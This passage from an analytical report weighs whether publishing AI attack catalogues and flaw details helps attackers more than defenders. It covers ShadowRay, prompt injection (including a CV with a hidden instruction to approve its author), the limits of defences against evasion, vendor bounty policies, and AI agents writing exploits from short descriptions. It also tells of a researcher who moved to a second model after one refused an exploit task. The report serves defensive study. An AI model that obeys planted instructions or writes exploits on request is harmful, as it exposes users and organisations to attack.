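The estimates differ partly because Kenna and Cyentia drew on many attack sensors, while CISA leaves out flaws that owners can do nothing about. Some KEV additions are older flaws, so the last figure is only a rough ratio.

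On any of these figures, attackers ignore the great majority of listed flaws, so adding 1,000 entries to a list doesn't produce 1,000 new kinds of attack. @IT warns that the CVE count changes with how people number and report flaws. If researchers have lately reported many minor flaws that no criminal would want, the gap between the two lists would widen without any change in attackers' behaviour.

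The low shares show that attackers are selective, but not how they choose which flaws to use. They might search the CVE list for promising entries, wait for somebody to publish exploit code, or start with a popular product and try different attacks on it. In about a fifth of the 888 KEV cases, attackers were using the flaw by the day its CVE entry came out, so at least the first of them must have learned of it elsewhere. For the other four fifths, the dates can't show whether attackers learned of the flaw from its CVE entry, because CISA may list a flaw long after attacks on it begin.

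Kenna and Cyentia's charts show that attacks on flaws attackers have already chosen accumulate at much the same pace whether the flaw's official severity score is high or low. Kenna and Cyentia think this means attackers pay little attention to the scores, but the charts would look the same if attackers preferred severe flaws and then attacked every chosen flaw at the same pace.

AI catalogues are also far shorter than the CVE list. Nobody can read 85,000 CVE entries in a year, but a patient attacker could read all 178 techniques and sub-techniques in ATLAS in a few days. He might still ignore most of them, but he would know about them.

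### ShadowRay

Attackers sometimes use a publicly known weakness that defenders' lists omit. Ray is free software that spreads AI work over many computers. Users submit work through its Jobs API, which did not check whether they had permission. Anyone who could reach the API over the internet could therefore run programs on the owner's machines.

In late 2023 Ray's developers dealt with several newly reported flaws, but they disagreed with security researchers about this one. The developers regarded the missing check as a feature because they expected people to run Ray only on closed networks. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) explains that security scans left the weakness out because of the dispute. Unknown attackers exploited it for seven months, stealing sensitive information and using the computers to mine cryptocurrency. The paper reports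 an estimated cost of almost $1 billion for the hijacked machines and computing time, but doesn't explain how that figure was calculated.

Publication probably caused only a small part of the damage. Attackers who installed Ray could easily discover that it accepted work without asking for a password, so by Swire's argument secrecy would not have lasted. The campaign seems to have begun around August or September 2023, before the developers' response and seven months before the security company Oligo made it public in March 2024, which suggests that some attackers needed no announcement. The public description may have drawn in others later, though nobody seems to have counted them.

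The dispute did more, because it left the program without a built-in check and scanners with nothing to report. An owner who scanned her system and got a clean result might reasonably have concluded that it was safe, which is worse than knowing she hadn't checked. A line in the scan report saying that strangers could run programs on her computers would have been enough for her to put them behind a firewall, even if nobody had settled whether the behaviour was a flaw or a feature.

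The scanner entry was missing because of the dispute, and its absence therefore seems to have caused most of the avoidable harm. Some owners would have ignored the warning, as many ignore others. But in the simple model, an entry would have raised d, the share of defenders who act, while hardly changing k, because many attackers evidently knew already.

### Attackers who do without research methods

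Research papers on evasion often compute gradients, which show how a small change to each part of an input would change the model's answer. An attacker can use gradients to find the smallest change that fools the model. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that real attackers use much simpler tactics, and that security staff have therefore given defences against the attacks in these papers a low priority.

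Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harmful events involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from inputs of this kind, according to their conference slides. They then asked a security company for data from its detector of phishing websites, which trick people into giving up passwords. In July 2022 the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 samples, most of which were unlike anything in its training data. The team examined some of the rest more closely and found tricks that had been known for decades. Its project page has screenshots of 100 evasive pages.

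The sample would miss sophisticated attackers who fooled the detector completely. The company sent a page to human experts when its detector was unsure, so if somebody had used gradients well enough to make the detector confident that a fake page was legitimate, nobody would have flagged the page for the researchers. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge in the slides that they can't yet prove that real attackers don't compute gradients.

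The team's economic argument is good, though. A real attacker picks the method that works with the least expense and effort, and skill can replace elaborate computation. In a 2021 contest to get past a phishing detector in as few attempts as possible, the first-placed and third-placed teams relied only on their knowledge of the subject. The winners needed 320 attempts and the third-placed team 608, but the third-placed team was the first to submit a solution and the winners were the last. A criminal might accept another 288 attempts to finish sooner. Research papers rarely measure the expense or effort of an attack, and only three of the 88 papers on attacks and defences that the team reviewed gave any cost in money.

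RAND's *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* similarly concludes that attacks meant to hide objects from military AI require a lot of knowledge and are hard to carry out, while older methods can be cheaper and often work better. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world cases, drawn mainly from ATLAS, and notes that academics carried out some of them without malice, so it is unclear who would want to do the same maliciously.

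The evidence has not grown much since. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a study of network intrusion detection systems, still cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the claim that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade such a system.

These findings are more reassuring for publishers of advanced research than for publishers of lists. If attackers prefer simple methods, a list's simple entries are the most useful to them, and a short description may be all they need. Prompt injection, for example, can work with an ordinary sentence. Apruzzese and colleagues collected their phishing data before chatbots became widely popular, so their study offers little evidence of how criminals learned to attack chatbots.

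### Public maps after September 11

After the September 11 attacks in 2001, some American agencies removed maps and other geographic data from public view in case terrorists used them. Two agencies that produce such data asked RAND, a research organisation, how much the data would help an attacker. In *America's Publicly Available Geospatial Information*, Baker, Lachman and colleagues (2004) searched more than 5,000 federal websites and selected 629 datasets that seemed most likely to describe important sites such as airports and tunnels.

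| Finding | Share of the 629 datasets | Number at most |
|---|---|---|
| Potentially useful to an attacker | Under 6% | 37 |
| Useful and not available elsewhere | Under 1% | 6 |
| Essential, so that an attack would fail without it | None | 0 |

Baker and colleagues distinguish choosing a target from planning an attack on it. Public data can help attackers choose a target, but they rarely depend on one dataset because there are so many possible targets and sources. To plan an attack, they need recent details such as a building's internal layout and its guards' routines. These are seldom public, so attackers would more likely visit the place, read trade journals or talk to someone who knows it.

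This supports the claim that publishing general information adds little to what attackers already have. Similarly, a catalogue of AI attacks doesn't show how a particular company has set up its chatbot. But a catalogue may help more with planning than a map does, because it describes methods of attack rather than locations.

Baker and colleagues at RAND judged how useful datasets would be to attackers by reasoning about what attackers need, without observing any attackers. By the time the study came out, agencies had stopped publishing the datasets that were both useful and unique. The team doesn't rule out that attackers could exploit public data, and it recommends reviewing each dataset for its usefulness to attackers, its uniqueness and what society would lose if it were removed.

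### Has a catalogue led to an attack?

None of these studies traces an incident to ATLAS, NIST's taxonomy or an OWASP list, but none set out to find such a link. Colter and colleagues don't report what the ShadowRay attackers had read. MITRE added the case to ATLAS only after the attacks had become public, so that entry can't have inspired them. Apruzzese and colleagues examined the tricks on phishing pages but didn't look at where the pages' makers had learned them.

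A catalogue could also contribute to an attack indirectly, by leading readers to more detailed material. For example, Colter and colleagues illustrate ATLAS's entry on jailbreaking (getting a language model to ignore its safety rules) by naming a person who has published a collection of working methods. A reader who used that collection might leave evidence of the methods but not of the catalogue that led them there, and an attention hazard would be just as hard to trace.

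Better incident reports would help a little in showing whether attackers use what defenders publish. In September 2024 MITRE opened a website where trusted contributors can exchange anonymised reports of AI incidents. Colter and colleagues list the affected AI and its users, the attacker, and how the incident was detected as useful to share. Contributors could add what the attacker had read, in the rare cases where a seized computer or a leaked chat reveals it.

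Researchers could also set up decoy AI systems and count attempts at each technique before and after MITRE adds it to ATLAS. They would have to compare these counts with those for similar techniques that MITRE hadn't yet listed. MITRE often adds a technique because attackers have started to use it, so attempts might keep rising even if no attacker read the entry.

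## What does publication achieve when a listed threat has no fix?

Publishing a threat helps defenders most when they can fix the underlying weakness. Some attacks on AI systems have no known complete fix, and some experts doubt that one will ever exist. In the simple model, these attacks have a small m, the share of successful attacks that a mitigation prevents. If m were zero, publication could never reduce harm, however many defenders read the list. Anyone who wants to publish such a threat therefore has to show that defenders can do something useful other than fix the flaw.

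### Why programmers can patch SQL injection but not prompt injection

SQL is a language that programs use to send commands to a database. Suppose a shop's website lets staff look up customers by surname, and a careless programmer has written it to paste whatever the user types into an SQL command. In an attack called SQL injection, an attacker types a piece of SQL instead of a surname, and the database may run it and return every customer's address.

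The repair is a "parameterised query". The programmer sends the database a command with a blank in it and sends the surname separately. The database treats whatever goes into the blank as a surname, even if it is a valid command, so the attack on that query fails however the attacker words it.

David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have nothing like the blank. The NCSC published the piece in December 2025. A model receives the developer's instructions and the outside material as one stream of text, and predicts what comes next from all of it. A recruiter might ask a model whether a CV meets the requirements. If the candidate has hidden a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve her, the model may do so.

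Developers can mark the CV as data, train the model to prioritize their own instructions, or scan the CV for suspicious text. These measures make an attack less likely to succeed, but David C points out that they all try to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that has none. He is especially wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can endlessly reword the text. He concludes that, unlike SQL injection, prompt injection may never be completely preventable.

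This is a good argument but not a proof. People also receive instructions and information in the same language, and a CV that orders an experienced recruiter to hire its author seldom fools her. Future models might become equally hard to fool. But swindlers sometimes fool experienced people, and an attacker can send the same model a thousand CVs.

### Why evasion is hard to repair

Evasion attacks exploit a weakness in what a model has learned. Training adjusts a very large number of values in the model until it labels its example photographs correctly, so no programmer writes a rule for recognising cats. Some of the patterns the model picks up are not ones that people use, and an attacker who disturbs them can change the label without changing what a person sees. Engineers call an input altered this way an adversarial example.

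A programmer can't fix an image classifier's vulnerability to altered images by correcting a line of code, because no faulty line causes it. Training the model on altered images makes similar alterations less effective, but it may also make the model less accurate on unaltered ones. In experiments by Fenaux and colleagues, defended classifiers made about twice as many errors on unaltered CIFAR-10 images as undefended ones, an increase few companies would accept from a software patch.

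Poisoning can be hard to undo for a related reason. When NIST announced the 2024 edition of its taxonomy, it noted that making a model unlearn particular bad examples can be difficult. A developer may delete the tulips labelled "rose" from her collection, but a model she has already trained will still have learned from them.

### What officials and developers say about defences

In the same announcement, NIST warns that "no foolproof method exists as yet" for protecting AI from misdirection. One reason it gives is that training datasets are far too large for people to monitor and filter. Apostol Vassilev, who co-wrote the taxonomy, said that theoretical problems with securing AI remained unsolved and that anyone who claimed otherwise was selling snake oil. NIST's "as yet" leaves room for a solution, while David C is more pessimistic, though only about prompt injection.

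Developers have said similar things about their own products. In December 2025 OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025). It was discussing the agent in its Atlas browser, which reads web pages and clicks on things for the user. Gizmodo's *OpenAI's Outlook on AI Browser Security Is Bleak* adds that OpenAI expects a fast response to new attacks to keep reducing the risk. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that finds individual working attacks so that the company can patch them before criminals use them.

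The statements from 2026 are no more optimistic. In June, Ariel Fogel of OWASP told a London security conference that prompt injection was still an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). Mick McNeil, who runs Deliverance AI, said that no vendor could honestly promise to catch every injection (Constantin, 2026, *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail*). The admission is more believable because vendors normally have a reason to exaggerate what their products can do, but it also gives them an excuse when a product fails.

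SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta* explains that defences that did well in their inventors' tests have often failed when determined testers adapted their attacks. It cites a Google study of public web pages, which found that malicious prompt injection attempts rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. But it describes the best-known cases as research demonstrations and says no company had yet suffered a famous, large-scale disaster.

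### The argument for keeping quiet

A criminal who builds a tool to exploit an ordinary software flaw risks losing his investment when the software's maker patches it. Suppose the tool costs €20,000 to build and earns €2,000 a week. If he expects a patch after five weeks, he can expect to lose €10,000 and has no reason to build it. If experts have announced that the flaw is permanent, he can expect to recover his costs in ten weeks and profit for years.

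A list that reports a lasting weakness could encourage attacks even if it describes no method. Listing a threat without mitigations also suggests that the weakness will last, though less strongly. Defenders learn about a danger they can't remove, and if they would have used the system anyway, the warning only worries them.

However, if no patch for a flaw is coming, an embargo on disclosing it would have to last as long as people use the system. During that time, developers who don't know about the flaw would keep building products that have it.

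David C expects a wave of breaches similar to those from SQL injection if companies put language models into most of their software without designing for prompt injection. SQL injection became known in the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL and few had protected themselves. Safer defaults made the attack rare only after a decade of break-ins and leaks. An early warning is valuable even without a fix, because a company can drop a risky feature more easily while planning a product than after customers start using it.

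### Blaze's master keys

In 2003, locksmiths and a computer scientist argued over whether publishing a security flaw helps defenders more than attackers. Many offices, schools and blocks of flats use master-keyed locks, where each tenant's key opens one door and the caretaker's master key opens them all. *Cryptology and Physical Security* (Blaze, 2002) describes a flaw in this arrangement that lets someone with a single ordinary key, and access to the lock it opens, make a master key for the whole building.

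Matt Blaze, then at AT&T Labs, found that someone with an ordinary key and access to its lock could make a building's master key with a file, a few blank keys and no special skill, and leave no evidence. With the building managers' cooperation, he tried the method on ten lock systems from five manufacturers. It worked on all ten, usually within minutes. The weakness came from the usual way of making one lock accept both an ordinary key and a master key, so better workmanship didn't remove it.

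Blaze first showed his paper on master-keyed locks privately to people in the lock trade, the police and the security field. A copy leaked onto the internet, and in January 2003 AT&T sent an alert to law enforcement agencies. In *Master-Keyed Lock Vulnerability*, Blaze (2003) told the public that no simple and completely effective countermeasure existed, short of replacing the locks with a system that had no master key. His paper gave the full procedure, so it helped attackers far more than an entry in ATLAS would.

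#### Why locksmiths objected

In *Keep it secret, stupid!*, Blaze (2003) recalls that most of the angry letters he received complained both that everyone already knew about the method and that it was too dangerous to publish. He thought these complaints cancelled each other out, but they could both be true if "everyone" meant locksmiths, because a method can be well known in the trade and still be new to burglars.

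The technique for copying master keys was news to many customers. In *Master Key Copying Revealed*, Schwartz (2003) reports that Lloyd Seliber, who trained locksmiths for the manufacturer Schlage, told the *New York Times* that he taught it in his classes. Marc Weber Tobias, a lock expert who advised the police, replied that security managers didn't know about it. Tobias also gave the instructions and materials to a 15-year-old, who made a working master key.

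The locksmiths had a better argument, which Blaze summarises in a later series of posts as the view that the flaw would be so painful and expensive to fix that everyone was better off if people kept quiet. Sassaman (2003), in *[IP] Master Key Copying Revealed (Matt Blaze of ATT Labs)* adds that people in physical security generally thought users were not the best judges of the threats they faced. On this view, a warning might frighten a school into buying expensive locks when its real problem was an unlocked window.

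#### What a repair would have cost

After a break-in with a home-made master key, the owner has to rekey every lock in the system one by one and hand out new keys. Each lock remains exposed until it is rekeyed.

In 2000, Princeton University had to change the locks on more than 800 rooms after two employees lost a master key. The work took over five weeks and cost an estimated $30,000, according to The Daily Princetonian's *Lock changes near completion five weeks after loss of master key* (2000). That is less than $40 a room. But if the new locks also had an ordinary master key, as seems likely in student housing, they had the flaw that Blaze later described. Removing it would have meant giving up master keys or buying a different kind of lock.

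Some locks resisted the attack, but they had sold badly. One kind, the master-ring lock, was easier to defeat by taking it apart, though. Blaze blames the poor sales on secrecy, since customers who didn't know about the risk had no reason to pay for protection. Seliber's experience suggests that ignorance was only part of the problem. Schlage recommended harder-to-copy keys, which added only 1 to 2 percent to the cost of a door, but builders were often told to choose something cheaper.

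#### What happened afterwards

By March 2003, a magazine for building managers was advising readers on how to respond to Blaze's attack. The locksmiths interviewed in Windle's *Key Control Gains New Urgency* considered the attack less of a risk than a thief borrowing a master key and copying it, which was easier. They still recommended locks whose blank keys were hard to buy, a separate master key for each floor or wing of a tall building, and no master key for the most sensitive rooms. For blocks of flats, their trade association suggested keeping a key to each flat in a safe.

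None of this repaired the lock, but it limited what one home-made key could open. Blaze had given much the same advice in his fact sheet. Nobody seems to have counted how many managers followed the advice or how many burglars used the paper. The case therefore shows that a warning can produce sensible advice, but not that buildings became safer.

Some criminals could probably make master keys without the paper. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2003) mentions a thief who in 1994 made a master key to a set of safe-deposit boxes and stole $1.5 million in jewels. He also argues that publication would have been useful even if no better lock existed, because many customers might have decided against master keys if they had known how easy the keys were to make.

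### Can buyers decline?

Schneier's argument applies to AI. David C advises that a language model may be the wrong tool if a system's security can't tolerate the risk that remains after every reasonable precaution. A buyer who therefore doesn't use the model prevents all the attacks that would have come through it, even though nobody has fixed the model.

In the simple model, not deploying a system counts as a perfect mitigation. Suppose k = 0.8 and r = 5, as before, and one company in five drops the risky feature because of the list. Harm then falls by about 5%, despite the extra attempts. But the benefit disappears if attackers move on to the remaining companies.

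A company can usually decline to buy an AI agent, but the people an attack would harm often have no say in the decision. A bank's customer, for example, doesn't choose the software that handles her complaint. McNeil argues that banks remain accountable when their agents fail, which at least gives the bank a reason to consider her interests. Blaze says that when he visits friends whose flats can be opened with a master key, he makes them change to a lock with a single key, but the only similar step a bank customer can take is to change banks.

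A buyer also needs to know that the weakness will last. If she thinks a patch will arrive in a month, she may install the system now and wait. Telling her that a patch is unlikely helps her decide whether to install the system, but it also helps a criminal judge whether an attack tool is worth building.

### Can designers limit the damage?

The NCSC's main advice is that designers should assume an attacker will sometimes control the model, and use ordinary software to restrict what it can then do. David C recommends that when a model reads material from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's level, a rule that came out of an online discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista.

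For example, a model that reads a stranger's email should be able to do only what the company would let the stranger do. It could look up opening hours but not another customer's address. If the email contains a planted instruction to send that address, the model may follow it, but the program that controls access will block the request. The hotel's €50 refund limit and the separate master key for each floor of a building worked in a similar way.

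Designers can restrict what agents do without waiting for better models, but the restrictions remove some features customers want. SC Media describes a rule that an agent should do at most two of three things: read untrusted material, use sensitive systems, and change things in the outside world. An assistant that reads incoming invoices, checks them against the accounts and pays them does all three. If a person has to approve each payment, the assistant is safer but saves less work.

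The article reports that trial projects have failed because their agents were too restricted to be useful. It also says that no mainstream agent tool had adopted CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design in which the model proposes each action and a separate program with fixed rules decides whether to allow it. Designers can therefore act on the threat, but many have chosen not to.

Design limits help less against evasion, because the wrong answer may itself do the damage. A program that only sorts holiday photographs can do little harm by mislabeling one, but a driverless car has to act on what its sensors detect, and it can't treat every stop sign as untrusted. Its designer could check signs against a map, though the map might be out of date.

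### Can insurers, regulators and researchers help?

Insurers and regulators can put pressure on companies that ignore a voluntary list. An insurer could charge more to cover an agent that breaks the two-out-of-three rule, and a regulator could forbid such agents in hospitals. This pressure could also protect people who have no say in buying the agent, such as the bank's customer.

Regulators and insurers need requirements they can check. Nobody can meet a requirement to "be secure against prompt injection", but an inspector can check whether an agent can make payments without approval. David C links his advice to a European standard, ETSI TS 104 223, which sets basic security requirements for AI systems and could serve as a starting point. Insurers also need records of past losses to set a sensible price. If prompt injection has caused few large losses so far, insurers can ask applicants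 about their designs but will struggle to calculate a premium.

Publishers hope that researchers who learn about a problem will work on it. Vassilev said that NIST was encouraging people to come up with better defences. The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and David C names a 2025 paper from Google and ETH Zurich as one of the first major publications on limiting such attacks through design. Naming the problem may have helped, although the popularity of chatbots would probably have attracted researchers anyway.

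Drawing attention to a threat doesn't guarantee a solution, because a research funder can pay people to look for a fix but can't ensure that one exists. According to Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, academics were asking in 2006 whether machine learning could be secure, and NIST still knew of no foolproof way to secure it in 2024. Piao and colleagues also observe that universities and companies both benefit from a repeating cycle of proposing defences and breaking them.

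### Which flaws do vendors agree to fix?

The effect of publishing a threat that has no fix depends largely on whether the companies that sell AI consider the flaw their responsibility. Piao and colleagues studied this by examining company policies on which flaws outside researchers may report and whether the company will pay for them. Of the 264 AI vendors they took from product lists by Gartner, a market research firm, 96 had no public channel for reporting flaws. Only 48 of the other 168 mentioned AI flaws in their policies.

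The table shows how often these policies accepted or excluded some of the main types.

| Type of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model) | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (made-up answers) | 1 | 6 |

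The numbers are small and leave out most vendors. A vendor that says nothing about AI may still accept a report under its general rules. Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, didn't mention AI flaws in its policy but fixed one that let an attacker run programs through prompt injection.

The Cursor case also helps explain why vendors accept reports of prompt injection more often than they exclude them, even though they can't eliminate the problem. A vendor that can't stop its model from following a planted instruction may still be able to fix its product so that the instruction can't run a program. Vendors were most willing to accept flaws that their policies defined by the damage they cause, such as giving someone access to another customer's data.

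Vendors were much less willing to accept reports of jailbreaking. Google explains in its policy that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session, and that preventing it completely may not be feasible. But across all types of AI flaw, only two vendors gave being unable to patch a flaw as a reason for excluding it. Eight said researchers had to show more harm, and seven said the model was behaving as expected.

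OpenAI, one of the two, considered flaws in a model's behaviour unsuitable for its bounty programme because nobody could fix them directly, and asked people to report them through another channel without a reward. Its work on the Atlas browser shows that it didn't ignore them. Of the 33 programmes that did pay for AI flaws and made their rewards public, 20 used the same scale as for other flaws, nine generally paid more and four paid less.

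A researcher may also have trouble finding the right company to tell, because many vendors build their products on another company's model. The vendor can restrict what the model has access to, but retraining it is up to the developer, who may not know what the vendor has connected to it. Piao and colleagues recommend that vendors either pass such reports on to the developer or say publicly whose models they use, so that researchers can contact the developer directly.

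## Has AI made a bare description as useful to attackers as instructions?

A private report gives a company time to repair a flaw, but only if attackers who hear a little about the flaw can't quickly work out the rest. Patrick Fussell recalls in his article for IBM that six years ago, an inexperienced attacker who read about a technique still had to set up a practice system and find out why his attempts failed. Defenders could use that time. If an AI agent can do the same work in minutes, one sentence about a flaw may be almost as dangerous as finished code.

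AI already seems to have made a bare description as useful to attackers as instructions for some flaws in named products, though most of the evidence is anecdotal. This is less of a concern for catalogues, which describe classes of attack and rarely identify where a particular product is vulnerable.

Researchers commonly give a vendor up to 90 days to release a patch before they publish a flaw. According to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, the security analyst Himanshu Anand thinks this custom rests on four assumptions that are now false: that the finder is probably the only person who knows of the flaw, that anyone else who finds it will take their time, that the vendor has a head start on the patch, and that attackers need days or weeks to turn a patch into an exploit.

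### GPT-4 and 15 known flaws

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of how much a description helps an attacker. They tested a GPT-4 agent on 15 known flaws. The agent exploited 13 of them (87%) when given the CVE description, but only one (7%) without it. It could often exploit a flaw that had been described to it, but could rarely find one by itself.

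The sample was small, so the true success rate with a description could be anywhere from about 62% to 96%. The agent could also search the web, and critics objected that exploit code for many of the flaws was already public. If so, the agent may have used the description mainly to search for that code. The team kept its prompts private, which made the result hard to check.

### What developers saw in 2026

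Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the OCaml programming language, shared a fix for a path traversal flaw so that others could discuss it. Such a flaw lets a visitor fetch files from outside the folder that a website is supposed to serve. In August 2026 he said that within about ten minutes of sharing the fix, his own website was receiving requests that attempted path traversal (quoted in Willison, 2026). The discussion alone normally takes a few days.

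Madhavapeddy also took the attacker's role and reported that his agents could find the exploit "just by knowing roughly what it was about" (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*). According to tl;dr sec's *Bug Rumors → Exploits, Version Control DFIR, Agentic Worms*, Claude Fable refused the task, so he used DeepSeek V4 Pro, which wrote an exploit from a vague description in under a minute.

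The requests to Madhavapeddy's website are poor evidence about bare descriptions, because anyone watching could see the repair, including the lines of code it changed. The requests may also have been unrelated to the repair, since automated scanners have tried path traversal on websites for decades. He took them as a sign that programs were watching public code, and the timing makes that plausible, but one website and ten minutes are too little evidence to confirm it.

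His test with DeepSeek is more relevant, but the accounts of it don't mention a run with the same code and no hint, like the one in Fang and colleagues' experiment. Without that comparison, it's unclear whether the agent needed the hint.

Anand also worked from a patch. After the developers of React, a popular toolkit for building websites, released some security fixes, he used a language model to help him turn the changes into an exploit in 30 minutes, a task that used to take experienced engineers days. His exploit could only stop a test application running on his own computer, which is often easier than taking an application over. Arora and colleagues' results from decoy computers in 2002 and 2003 suggest that attackers were learning from patches long before AI agents existed, so the new part of Anand's account is the speed.

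In May 2026 the finder of a serious Linux flaw called Dirty Frag and the distributors of Linux agreed to keep it secret for five days, but the embargo failed the same day. The Decoder reports that outsiders who had independently discovered the same class of flaw published it within hours. *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead* (2026) gives a different account, in which a researcher who uses the name _SiCk followed a link to the public fix, worked out what it repaired and wrote a working exploit. The developers might have preserved the secret by keeping the fix private too if _SiCk learned of the flaw from it, but not if outsiders had already found the flaw independently.

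All these stories come from people who had something alarming to report. A developer who posts a fix and sees nothing unusual has little reason to write about it, so the stories can't show how often a hint leads to an attack.

### A controlled comparison

In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to write both an exploit and a repair for the same flawed software. The repair had to stop the exploit and leave the software working. The researchers wrote automatic tests to score the results, usually on a scale from 0 to 1.

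The main experiments used five pieces of software with no public solutions for the agents to look up. Four had flaws that the researchers had investigated themselves, including some that they had reported privately and that were still unfixed. The fifth was a protocol variant that they had constructed. In some runs the agents also received a hint about where in the source code to look, so the experiments also tested how much hints help.

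On average across the systems tested, the hint raised repair scores by 0.11 to 0.19 in three of the five environments and made no difference in the other two. In a separate experiment with GPT-6 Sol, Heldt and colleagues compared matched attack runs with and without the hint. The hint improved one of seven, made two worse and left four unchanged, and the average score fell by 0.095.

This doesn't support the fear that hints mainly help attackers, but seven pairs are far too few to rule out a large benefit. GPT-6 Sol was also bad at these attacks, with an average score of 0.118, so a hint may not have helped because the agent couldn't have completed the attack anyway. Asking an agent to write an exploit also implies that a flaw exists, which may be the most valuable part of a rumour.

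The same study reports a more recent success rate than Fang and colleagues' 87%. Three systems tried to exploit and repair 209 publicly disclosed flaws in how programs use memory. For both tasks, the systems received a diagnostic record of the crash each flaw caused.

| System | Successful exploits | Successful repairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 201 (96%) | 178 (85%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 167 (80%) | 120 (57%) |
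| GPT-5.3-Codex | 161 (77%) | 175 (84%) |

An attacker with one of these models and the crash record could therefore expect to exploit most such flaws. But a crash record is more specific than a CVE description, and some of the flaws may have been in the models' training data, so the 96% doesn't show how much models have improved since 2024 at working from a description alone.

Attacks and repairs have different criteria for success, so the scores don't show which side AI helps more overall. Attack scores were higher in three of the five private environments and repair scores in two. The choice of model also made a big difference. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.60 for attacks and 0.22 for repairs, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.13 and 0.23.

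### Say less, or fix faster?

Some developers have concluded that they should reveal less before a fix is ready. Madhavapeddy thinks open source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse, need to change how they respond to flaws. He considered three ways to do so and found a problem with each, according to tl;dr sec.

- **Private repairs.** Developers can prepare a fix in a private workspace on GitHub, the website where many of them share code, but they then lose access to the automatic tests that would check it.
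- **Continuous updates.** Google can send Chrome users a new version at any time. The author of a small library can't do this, because other people have built it into a hundred products he doesn't control.
- **Blocking attacks on the network.** Large cloud companies can filter out an attack before it reaches their customers' software. Open source projects have no network of their own to filter.

Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead the security team for the Go programming language, draws nearly the opposite lesson in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026). He used to tell new colleagues to answer every security report promptly, because the person reporting a flaw brought rare knowledge and kept it secret until the team had a fix. Now developers and attackers can both get that knowledge from a language model, so the report and the secrecy are both less valuable. He wants developers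 to focus on working out which suspected flaws are real, fixing those quickly and preventing new ones.

Valsorda was uncomfortable with this conclusion. The developers of curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, had stopped accepting security reports for a month. A few days before he wrote, he had argued that this went too far, but he could no longer think of a reason why answering reports was the best use of their time.

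The two lessons depend on different guesses about what attackers would have found without the hint. If they would have found the flaw that week anyway, keeping quiet protects nobody, and waiting for an embargo to end leaves users exposed for longer. If they wouldn't have looked, the hint may cause the attack. Madhavapeddy's test doesn't show which is true, because his agent might have found the flaw without the hint.

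Some evidence supports Valsorda's view. When Anand reported a flaw that let customers of an online shop pay nothing, he learned that ten other people had reported it within six weeks. Willison quotes Willy Tarreau, who works on security for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, as saying that duplicate reports of flaws from different people now arrive every day, which never used to happen. If so many honest people are finding the same flaws, some criminals are probably finding them too.

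But duplicate reports are a biased sample, because they leave out flaws that only one person can find. Developers would learn more by measuring what share of embargoed flaws a second person reports before the fix comes out. Embargoes protect few users if that share is nine in ten, but they may still be worthwhile if it's one in ten.

Even an attacker who could find a flaw unaided may save a lot of money by hearing about it. Suppose a thorough search of one library costs €20 in computing, and there are 10,000 libraries. Searching them all costs €200,000, but a rumour that names the right one cuts the cost to €20. An attacker who is targeting one company and knows which libraries it uses saves much less.

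Valsorda also admits that it is only "sort of" true that anyone can run these models. He expected freely downloadable models to catch up within one to three months. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute found that two leading downloadable models performed about as well on cyber tasks as restricted models from four and five months earlier (reported in Kimmich and John, 2026, *Open by Default After AI*). Until downloadable models catch up, developers may still have good reason to keep a flaw secret if only the best restricted models can find it.

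Developers can reveal less and fix faster at the same time. Tarreau (2026) wrote that embargoes "now play against security", so he releases fixes at once and leaves unnecessary details out of the accompanying notes. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Yves-Alexis Perez (2026) of Debian, a project that packages Linux and other free software, objected that omitting details also hides which changes matter for security. A distributor that doesn't recognise a change as a security fix may leave it for later.

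Embargoes also take work. In April, Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates security reports for several large projects, questioned on the same mailing list whether there was any point in handling some of them under embargo (Stanley (2026)). The next day, in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, he described his projects' processes as "bursting at the seams" (Stanley (2026)). According to Willison, the developer of rclone, a file-copying program, received about 20 security reports in the project's first ten years and more than 40 in one month of 2026. About three quarters of them contained something worth looking at.

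Even if a flaw is kept perfectly secret, the secrecy protects users only until the fix comes out. The release notice for Madhavapeddy's library, *Cohttp 6.3.0 released (OSEC-2026-16)*, asked people to upgrade as soon as possible. On 30 August, Debian's *CVE-2026-82481* still marked all of Debian's versions of the library as vulnerable. Anyone using those versions was at risk from an attacker who had read the fix.

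### The NHS closes its code

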